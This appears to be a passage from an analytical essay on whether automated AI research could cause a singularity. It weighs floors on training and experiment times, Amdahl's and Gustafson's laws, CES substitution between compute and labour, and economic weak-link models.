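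According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same dividing line in models of computer progress. There is no singularity if the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, but there is one if it works n² times as fast. In the second case, if the first interval is one year, infinitely many generations would fit into about 20 months.

A slow step in today's research therefore doesn't rule out a singularity, because the step might shrink quickly. For example, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) put the training time of a leading AI system at about three months, and examined whether this step would stop AI research from accelerating once AI did all of it. It argued that researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the next system more capable. Suppose the efficiency of AI software has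 to double five times before the pace of research doubles. A sixth doubling would let researchers train an equally capable system with half as much computation. If enough processors can share that work, the training takes half the time, and so does the whole round. Retraining slows the acceleration in this calculation but doesn't stop it.

Forethought also built a rough spreadsheet model that starts with a 100-day training run. The model reached infinity after about 5 months when all the computing power went to research and none to retraining, and after about 16 months when half went to continual retraining. Ord expects training time to stop falling, which would prevent the singularity in Forethought's model. Forethought's result is consistent with Ord's theorem, so the disagreement is over whether training time has a floor.

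### Growth under a floor

A floor allows very fast growth if it is low enough. The table assumes that each advance doubles capability.

| Interval | Growth in one year | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 100 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 20 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 10 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 5 years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |

If each advance multiplies capability by g and the interval between advances is T years, capability grows by a factor of g^(1/T) a year. A floor on T limits this factor as long as g stays the same. But a one-month floor sets the limit at g^12, which is too high to matter for most practical purposes.

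Burtsev finds a similar limit in his model of AI research. His reproduction number, R, compares how strongly an improvement in AI speeds up later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More researchers and computing power make the effect grow faster, but never by more than a factor of R per cycle. If R is 2, the effect can at most double each year with a one-year cycle, or quadruple with a six-month cycle.

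The gain per advance matters as much as the interval between advances. With a floor on that interval, growth eventually becomes linear if each advance adds a fixed amount to capability, or exponential if each advance multiplies capability by a fixed factor. If that factor keeps rising, growth can be faster than any exponential.

For example, suppose an advance comes every two years and each one squares capability. Starting from 2, capability goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion after ten years. The average time per doubling is two years in the first interval, one year in the second, six months in the third and three months in the fourth. These times resemble Solomonoff's series, but each interval contains twice as many doublings as the last and still takes two years.

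Ord therefore warns against using doubling times to look for a singularity. A doubling time can fall to zero because the gains get larger, even if the generation time stays the same. Rising growth rates don't prove there will be a singularity either. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the next, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

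Larger gains also don't guarantee that the next round will be shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, points out that a few generations of better and better AI researchers would not show that acceleration can last. It lists the time each generation takes as something to study alongside the size of the gains.

### The phases of an intelligence explosion

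Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he also expects capability to level off eventually. If an intelligence explosion does occur, he suggests that it might have four phases:

0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
1. AI does more and more of the research. Generation times fall towards the speed of machines, so the growth rate rises.
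2. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Further improvements become harder to find, and capability levels off.

The model with a fixed improvable share produces much the same pattern up to phase 2. In the example where intervals fall from ten years towards two, suppose again that each advance doubles capability. Growth is 7 per cent a year during the first interval, then 12, 19, 26, 32 and 36 per cent in the next five, and approaches a limit of 41 per cent. Someone who saw only the rising rates might wrongly extend them to infinity.

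Phase 3 needs a different explanation, because nothing in that model limits capability. Ord gives several possible reasons for a ceiling on capability. For instance, even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the available training data may lack what an AI system needs to learn certain skills. A ceiling would violate the boundlessness condition, so it would prevent a singularity even if generation times had no floor.

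How much progress happens before phase 3 depends on the floor and the height of the ceiling. With a one-month floor and a doubling each month, ten months of phase 2 would bring a thousandfold gain. The phases describe what an explosion could look like, but in an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord took the view that recursive self-improvement probably won't set one off.

### Projects that overlap

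One objection to the argument is that a slow project doesn't have to mean a long wait between results. The chip company AMD spent four years developing its Ryzen processor, according to PCWorld's *AMD says its Zen CPU architecture is expected to last four years* (2017). But Mike Clark, the chief architect of the Zen design used in Ryzen, told AnandTech that buyers want a new product every year. AMD's technology chief described a "constantly leapfrogging set of design teams" in AnandTech's *An Interview with AMD's CTO Mark Papermaster*.

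Like the staggered laboratories in the earlier example, such teams shorten the wait between results without necessarily making progress faster. Suppose four teams start from the same chip in successive years, and each needs four years to double its speed. The first chip four times as fast will arrive in year 8, the same year a single team would have delivered it.

Growth does speed up if the teams' improvements can be combined. If four teams each find a different way to double a chip's speed every four years, and one chip can use all four methods, its speed rises sixteenfold in that time instead of twofold. AI could also increase the number of teams. In the extreme case, the number of teams grows in proportion to capability and each team contributes another doubling. Capability then goes from 1 to 2 to 8 to 2,048 in twelve years, as in Ord's example where each round multiplies A by 2 to the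 power A.

In this extreme case, the intervals between advances have no floor, because more and more projects finish in each four-year period. There is still no singularity, because each project takes four years and uses only the results available when it began, so only finitely many projects can finish by any date. The floor on generation time is what prevents a singularity, so the argument against one is stronger if it relies on generation time instead of the interval between advances.

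A long project sets a floor on generation time only if later work has to wait for it, and often that work can start before the project ends. Forethought notes that researchers can keep improving AI software while the next system is training. A team may also borrow a good idea from another team's project and use it to help produce further improvements long before that project is finished.

At the other extreme, each new idea may depend on the one before. Liang argues that new insights in AI research arise this way, and that running more AI agents side by side therefore won't produce them sooner. But an agent that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days, so a fixed sequence of steps doesn't by itself set a floor on the intervals between ideas.

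### Larger advances in the same time

Another objection is that people may use better tools to take bigger steps instead of quicker ones. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about Amdahl's law after working with a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. Work that the processors could not share took up between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of his programs' running time. At 0.4 per cent, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 200 on such a machine, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 for simulations of beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow.

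His explanation was that people rarely use a bigger computer to run the same job. They keep the running time about the same and make the job larger, for instance by simulating a fluid in finer detail. The extra work is mostly work that processors can share, while the time for loading the program and similar tasks hardly changes. If s is the share of the running time on N processors that goes to work they cannot divide, the speed-up is

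S = s + (1 − s)N.

With s at 0.4 per cent and N at 1,024, S is about 1,020. If s stays the same, S grows without limit as N grows. This relationship, now called *Gustafson's law*, is about how much work a computer can do in a fixed time, while Amdahl's law is about how quickly it can finish a fixed amount of work.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two laws are the same. In his example, a program runs for 10 seconds on ten processors and spends 6 of those seconds on serial work, which the processors cannot share. A single processor would need 6 seconds for that work and 40 for the rest, or 46 in total, so the speed-up is 4.6. Both formulas give this result, but Gustafson's measures the serial work as a share of the 10 seconds (60 per cent), and Amdahl's measures it as a share of the 46 seconds (13 per cent).

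The apparent contradiction came from using the percentage from Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's. In Gustafson's experiments, the serial work took 0.4 per cent of the time on 1,024 processors but would take only about 0.0004 per cent on one. With that second figure, Amdahl's formula also predicts a speed-up of about 1,020. Shi recommended using times instead of percentages to avoid this confusion. In his example, the serial work takes 6 seconds however many processors there are, so the program can never finish in less time than that.

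The same applies to technological advances. In the example with a first interval of ten years, two years are residue and eight are improvable work. After three advances, the tools do the improvable work eight times as fast. Researchers could then finish the same work in one year, which would shorten the interval to three years. Or they could keep the interval at ten years and do improvable work that would once have taken 64 years.

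If eight times as much work leads to a much larger improvement, Gustafson's point is a serious objection to anyone reassured by a long interval. It doesn't make a singularity possible, because the theorem already allows for gains of any finite size in each round. The objection also depends on the residue staying the same as the advance gets bigger. Gustafson found this roughly true of loading programs, but a more ambitious drug or aircraft may need longer tests, and then larger advances would also take longer to arrive.

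## Why some steps of research may resist speeding up

The argument against a singularity requires that some steps of research cannot be sped up. Many steps are slow today, but a slow step supports the argument only if it would take just as long with far more researchers thinking a thousand times as fast.

Ord expects every feedback loop in AI research to have a minimum length. Some loops now take seconds, such as redesigning a scaffold, and others take decades, such as replacing the most advanced chip lithography (the technique that prints circuits onto silicon). He thinks AI could shorten each loop by a substantial factor before reaching its minimum. This is a judgement he hasn't derived, so its strength depends on what sets the minimum for each step.

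### Training runs

A training run produces a new AI system from data. Computers adjust the system's internal numbers, called weights, in a long series of updates, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no new chips. Training time is one of the two main obstacles it considers. If each generation of AI can build only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes months to train, the acceleration could stop.

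Eth and Davidson give two reasons to doubt that long training runs would hold back progress. Researchers can improve a system without a full training run, for instance with better prompts, better scaffolds or brief extra training. They can also use better algorithms to shorten the runs. Suppose a run takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of ten to train a larger system and the remaining factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days.

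If each run takes k times as long as the one before, the total time for all the runs is another geometric series. If the first run takes two months, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months when k is 0.9, or into 8 months when k is 0.75. If k is 1, there are six runs a year forever and no singularity. Eth and Davidson accept that k might not stay below 1, because research might stop accelerating if too much of each efficiency gain went into shorter runs instead of better systems.

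Forethought's note on retraining estimates the delay from this trade-off. If companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, retraining lengthens the acceleration by only about 20 per cent. Retraining roughly triples the time in Forethought's spreadsheet model, which assumes that AI takes over all the research suddenly, while runs still last 100 days. Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely in that case. If runs last 30 days at the start, retraining only doubles the time. Forethought warns that the delay could be much greater if companies can't divide the work of training among enough processors.

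Companies can divide this work only so far, because the updates have to happen in order. Suppose a 100-day run consists of a million updates, each taking about 8.6 seconds. More processors can share the calculations within an update, but they also need time to exchange results. If each update took at least a tenth of a second, the run would take a minimum of about 28 hours, however many processors it used. That minimum could fall, since a better algorithm might need fewer updates and faster chips might finish each one sooner.

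### The longest run worth doing

The length of today's training runs is weak evidence of how short a run could be, because companies choose how long to train. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this choice for a company that wants the best possible system by a deadline. The company can start now, or wait for better hardware and train for less time.

Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g a year. If a company delays the start of a training run by a short time of d years but keeps the same end date, each dollar buys a fraction g × d more computing power. A run that would have lasted L years also loses a fraction d/L of its training time. The gain and the loss are equal when L = 1/g, so this is the best length for the run. Better algorithms and rising budgets are further reasons to wait, and they add to g.

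| What improves while the company waits | g (per year) | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The research organisation Epoch AI, which published this analysis, later updated the figures for hardware and algorithms. It estimated that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. With these figures, the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach 8.6 months in about 2027. Runs were getting longer while AI tools were improving, because companies were putting more computation into each system.

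The formula implies that the longest training run worth doing gets shorter as progress speeds up. If hardware and algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would fall from 8.6 months to 26 days, and at a hundred times as fast, to less than three days. In each case, the computing power that a dollar buys, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of about 2.7 during the run. Training time would therefore shrink in proportion as progress sped up, so it would set no minimum on how long progress takes. But the formula gives only the longest run worth doing, and a three-day run might be technically impossible.

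*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives a reason to expect training runs to stay long for some years. It estimates that one round of building the next model takes weeks to months, much of it spent waiting for computers to finish the training. Automating the researchers' work would not remove that wait. Smaller models would train faster, but the essay argues that even today's leading models probably fall just short of being able to learn the skills needed to automate this research. It expects the models of 2028 to 2031 to be able to learn them, but also to be larger. This doesn't establish a permanent minimum for training time.

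### Experiments that must follow one another

Extra researchers can't do much to shorten a series of experiments if each one depends on the result of the last. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper about how to tell when human-level AI is one very large project away, argues that money speeds up a crash programme much less when teams have to solve problems in order than when they can work on separate problems at the same time.

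Standard economic models of research allow for diminishing returns, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

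Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, which he calls *parallelization technology*. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once. If L researchers are available and current methods allow at most P to work at the same time, the effective amount of research is the smaller of L and P.

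The result depends on how quickly P grows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each doubling of AI efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Suppose too that each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the last, because improvements get harder to find. The first doubling takes ten months, and current methods can initially use every available researcher.

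| Growth in usable researchers per doubling | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 50 months |
| 1.8-fold | 10, 8.9, 7.9, 7.0 | 90 months |
| 1.6-fold | 10, 10, 10, 10 | infinite |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If methods for dividing work keep up with the number of researchers, the standard models are right. If the methods fall somewhat behind, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, growth is exponential, at a constant rate.

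Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly these methods improve. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. He expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain. Copies of one system tend to have the same biases, so a hundred of them may add less than a few researchers who think differently.

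Trammell's limit depends on current tools, and he says it doesn't necessarily imply a hard physical limit on progress. With better robots and other tools, people may be able to redesign and rebuild the factory much faster.

Part of the limit comes from AI experiments themselves, which, like training runs, include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Researchers also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible version of a system at once, because a system with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) versions even if each weight could take only two values.

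### Chips and other physical processes

Designing a chip is mostly thinking and simulation, and faster computers speed up both. Manufacturing is harder to speed up because each disc of silicon goes through hundreds of steps in order, including chemical treatments that take a certain amount of time. This is partly why *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, focuses on software. The forecasters explain, in a passage quoted in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, that better algorithms can help train new systems almost immediately, while better chips take substantial time to produce at scale "using anything like our current methods".

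This qualification matters because a chemical treatment's minimum time limits production only while the factory uses that treatment. Engineers may find a faster treatment or a design that needs fewer steps. The decades that Ord gives for a new kind of lithography also include much human research and engineering, which AI could speed up. Chip production very probably has some minimum time, but today's schedules don't show what it is.

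Research steps most clearly resist speeding up when they involve waiting for a process that researchers can't hurry. A medical trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, however intelligent the researchers are. Robots that learn by handling real objects are limited in a similar way. A hundred robots can collect a hundred hours of experience in one hour, but if an action takes a day to show its effect, none of them can learn the result sooner. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* gives lengthy training in the physical world as an example of a step that limits the speed of an entire project.

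How much such steps matter depends on the field. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how AI affects fields from cancer treatment to software design. In the model, the effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A five-year trial is a severe bottleneck for a cancer drug, but the next AI system can be built without waiting for it. Slow biology could therefore set a minimum time between medical advances without affecting the loop in which AI improves AI.

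### Testing and approval by people

Steve Newman says simple models of AI research leave out collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, checking systems for safety and trying them out informally. He expects some of these tasks to be hard to automate. For example, it may take a person to judge whether a piece of writing is good, and people couldn't read fast enough to keep up if AI produced a thousand times as many drafts. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth slows if AI learns such tasks too slowly, because people then become the limiting factor.

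Companies or governments may insist on human approval even after AI can do the checking. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels as possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement. Such a rule could directly set a minimum time for each generation of AI. If the law required three months of testing before a new AI system could help build its successor, there could be at most four generations a year.

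Such a floor would last only as long as everyone followed the rule. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might add barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Competition would also give companies or countries a reason to shorten the tests.

### Newman's argument and the replies

*AI 2027* estimates how long each stage of AI progress would take if people did all the research without additional computing power. Going from an AI that can do any coding task in AI research to one that can do the whole job of the best human researcher would take 3.4 years. Reaching an AI researcher vastly better than any person would take another 19 years, and reaching an AI much better than people at every cognitive task would take 95 more. It then assumes that AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start of the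 first stage, 25 times at the start of the second and 250 times at the start of the third. At those speeds, the 117 years of work would take less than two years, even if research did not speed up further within each stage.

Newman objects that speed-ups this large require almost every part of the research to get faster. By Amdahl's law, a 250-fold speed-up is possible only if the part that doesn't get faster is at most 0.4 per cent of the original work, or about 35 hours in each year. If 1 per cent of the 117 years of work resisted speeding up, that part alone would take 14 months, and at 5 per cent it would take nearly six years. Newman adds that in practice the law often starts to matter at speed-ups of only twofold.

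The forecasters had already answered an objection of this kind by arguing that AI could make up for slow experiments by choosing better ones. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to twofold. But if AI is much better at *choosing* experiments, the same number can produce more than twice as much progress. Newman replied that AI research consists of many different activities, so great skill at one can't always make up for slowness in another. He also expected the ability to choose good experiments to arrive late.

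*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the judgement of AI systems and human experts about experiments, weakens this last point. It found that the gain in research progress from better choices doubled with every 4.6-point rise on an index of general AI capability. One version of the AI Futures Model, a newer model from the group behind *AI 2027*, had used about 8 points. With the faster rate, better choices alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent.

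*TasteVal* calls this outcome a "taste-only singularity", but better choices don't make an experiment shorter. By Ord's theorem, even doublings that arrive ever faster produce no singularity if each round of research takes a minimum time. The forecasters' reply shows that Amdahl's law can underestimate how much progress AI makes possible, but it doesn't rule out such a minimum.

In another reply, a commenter explained that the AI in the forecast that can do the best human researcher's job would probably have to match the best experts at basically everything except vision, leaving few tasks for people to slow down. Newman agreed that his points about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's stages. Tasks that are hard to automate could still delay such an AI, but they would slow research much less once it arrived. One of the forecasters maintained that the analysis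 already took bottlenecks into account, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This answers an objection about tasks that AI cannot yet do, but a fully automated step may still take a minimum time, which is a separate obstacle.

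AI may also help most with the steps where people are slowest. A person might take days to read the records of a long experiment, and can't watch it day and night. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find bugs before an experiment begins, monitor it constantly and stop it as soon as the important results are in. A step that has been slow for decades could then speed up more than the rest, so its slowness under human researchers is weak evidence that it belongs to the residue.

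Even if research were fully automated, experiments would still take time to run. One commenter on Newman's essay imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast as people. The commenter expected mathematics to advance more than a thousand times as fast, assuming it needs no computing for experiments. AI research does need computing for experiments, and the commenter thought Newman had said too little about this limit.

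### Fixed times and times that are only slow at present

Of the candidate steps, only observing processes that run at their own pace, such as changes in a patient or a cell culture, takes a clearly fixed amount of time. But much of AI research does not require such observations. Human approval takes a minimum amount of time for as long as someone insists on it. Making chips also takes a minimum amount of time with any given method, but this delays AI progress only when that progress needs new chips.

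Training runs and sequential experiments are much more central to AI research, but their lengths can change with algorithms, hardware and companies' choices. On existing chips, even a perfect algorithm would need at least one operation, which takes roughly a billionth of a second. Each cycle of a loop that improves only software therefore has a minimum length, but this argument doesn't show that the minimum is long enough to matter. Showing that it is days or weeks would require a reason why researchers can't keep reducing the number of steps that have to happen in order.

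## Whether the resisting steps can be replaced

A step that takes a minimum amount of time delays progress only while researchers still need it. For decades, biologists found the shapes of most proteins by growing crystals of them and recording how the crystals scattered X-rays. A crystal takes as long to grow for a brilliant biologist as for an average one, so this step seemed to resist improvement. The AI system AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequence, so biologists need far fewer crystals, though each still takes as long to grow.

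The second premise of the argument against a singularity is that nothing can replace the steps that resist improvement. But researchers may drop a slow step, reach the same result by another route, or choose projects that don't need it.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements when a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the other. For example, careful planning may let a laboratory learn as much from fewer experiments. But if the laboratory has to test every idea, adding planners will eventually not help unless it also runs more experiments.

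METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers how much more research a person would produce by writing eight times as much code. It notes that this depends on whether coding and the person's other activities are substitutes or complements. Suppose coding takes half the working day. The economist Tom Cunningham gives formulas for the two extremes in a 2025 essay. By Cunningham's formulas, output rises eightfold if the activities are perfect substitutes, because the researcher can spend the whole day coding. If they are perfect complements, needed in fixed proportions, output rises only by a factor of

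1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78.

This is Amdahl's law, which therefore assumes that one part of the work can never take the place of another.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Economists often describe them with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES. If research needs computing power, K, and research labour, L, which may come from people or AI, the function is

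Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the rate of research, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of computing power. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more computing power per worker.

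The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, and substitutes if σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^α × L^(1−α). In the table, computing power stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight, and only labour increases.

| Research labour, L | Complements (σ = 0.5, ρ = −1) | Borderline (σ = 1, ρ = 0) | Substitutes (σ = 2, ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
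| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Ceiling | 2 | none | none |

With ρ at −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero but 1/K stays at 1, so research never becomes more than twice as fast. With ρ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = (√K + √L)²/4, which grows without limit as L grows.

If there is a limit to how fast research can become, there is a minimum time between advances. If an advance takes ten years at the present rate and research can become at most twice as fast, another advance that needs as much research will take at least five years. In general, if an advance takes T₀ at the present rate and research can become at most C times as fast, the minimum is T₀/C. In Amdahl's law, C is 1/(1 − p), so the minimum is (1 − p)T₀, the same as in the model with a fixed improvable share.

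When a shortage sets the minimum time for research, that minimum falls as the scarce input grows. In the CES function, doubling the computing power doubles the ceiling on research speed and so halves the minimum time. But a second incubator doesn't make a cell culture grow faster, and substituting other inputs can't remove that physical minimum either. With ρ at 0.5, the function implies that enough researchers could complete any amount of research in a day, but only because it leaves out physical minimum times.

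### Growth held back by essential tasks

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower industries take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Similarly, the steps that resist improvement can take up a growing share of each interval as the intervals get shorter.

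Aghion and colleagues divide research into many complementary tasks. People do each task until a machine can do it, and the outcome depends on how far automation goes.

If automation stops at some share of the tasks, such as 90 per cent, the number of human researchers limits the production of ideas. If ideas also get harder to find, automation gives a one-time gain but does not raise the long-run growth rate.

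In another case, machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. People always have some tasks left, but they can concentrate on fewer and fewer. If machines take over a tenth each year, the number of researchers per remaining task doubles about every six and a half years, even if nobody new joins. This concentration can keep growth exponential without producing a singularity.

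If machines take over every research task, the model reaches infinity in finite time. The argument's second premise therefore matches the case where automation stops, and the argument's conclusion also holds when human tasks keep shrinking at a constant rate.

These results require σ to be below 1. If σ equals 1, a singularity can occur with only half the tasks automated, if new ideas raise output strongly enough. Above 1, it can occur without any further automation, because machines can make up for a shortage of researchers. Aghion and colleagues therefore think values below 1 are the natural ones to study.

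### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much such tasks, which they call weak links, could slow growth. They set σ at 0.3, so tasks are strong complements. They first consider what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

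[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, which gives Amdahl's limit. When σ is 0.3, the exponent is 0.43, so the limit is much tighter.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
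| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In the last row, the same share of the economy resists improvement in every column, but the ceiling varies more than two-thousandfold. The size of the resisting share is therefore little use for estimating the limit on growth unless one also knows how well other tasks can make up for that share.

The study's historical estimates suggest that the resisting share does not stay fixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 67 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, but only 19 per cent in 2023. In their model, the tasks stay the same while the procedures change. Farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been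 about 87 per cent lower. The two economists used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they themselves describe as heroic.

They then simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in production and research. In one version, machines improve relative to people at the rate seen across American business, 3.6 percentage points a year. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth begins at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

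In the slower version, the simulation gives nearly the same growth for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few forever. Growth later becomes explosive if machines take over every task, but if people keep a few, it falls to the rate at which people improve, set at 0.5 per cent a year. Decades of growth figures could therefore fail to show whether the second premise is true.

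The simulated numbers come from a March 2026 draft and are labelled as subject to change. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, reports 13 per cent growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because of earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to this kind of disagreement about weak links.

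Research also has weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may learn to make these choices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how quickly the ceiling on AI research would rise as AI learned more of the tasks that only people can do now.

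If people must do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour on the rest can raise research to at most (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people could do alone. The exponent is larger than in the formula for the whole economy because people move from the tasks AI has taken over to the remaining tasks. At the paper's central value of σ = 0.61, halving h raises this maximum almost sixfold.

The paper estimates that each doubling of total research effort reduces the human share by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the ceiling about elevenfold, although a twofold rise would be enough to keep research accelerating. The ceiling rose fast enough in 85 per cent of simulations. Reaching it also takes much more AI labour, and both the ceiling and the supply of labour grew fast enough in only 49 per cent of simulations. The calculation covers AI thinking in place of people but leaves out the computing power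 needed for experiments, which may be a separate limit.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

AI companies test their ideas by training and running AI systems, which takes many chips. Millions of AI researchers might design better experiments, but they would still have to share the available chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

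In their model, AI can do everything human researchers do, and the supply of chips is fixed. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require algorithms to improve explosively even with a constant number of human researchers, which the two economists find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to research.

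The value of σ was estimated from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method compares computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. If that relative price doubled, companies would use about six times as much computing power per employee with σ at 2.58, and the same amount as before with σ at zero.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu treated computing power itself as the input and obtained a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power a strong substitute for labour.

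The second version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted more of their spending to computing, which suggests that labour could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

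Data from the same four companies thus lead to opposite answers, depending on what counts as the scarce input. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed constant. They also had to estimate many wages from sources such as job advertisements.

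In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill accepted that better algorithms could change the first result. If an algorithm needs half as much computing for the same experiment, the effective price of research computing halves. The original calculation left out this fall in price, so it overstated how strongly companies had responded to each price reduction. Assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, he obtained a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10.

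This moves the estimate from strong substitutes to weak complements, but the evidence does not rule out a value of 1. Small differences in σ also greatly change how much research could speed up. With equal weights and a fixed supply of chips, a σ of 0.89 implies that research could become at most about 270 times as fast. That limit falls to about 14 times if σ is one standard error lower, and rises to a 30-digit number if σ is one standard error higher.

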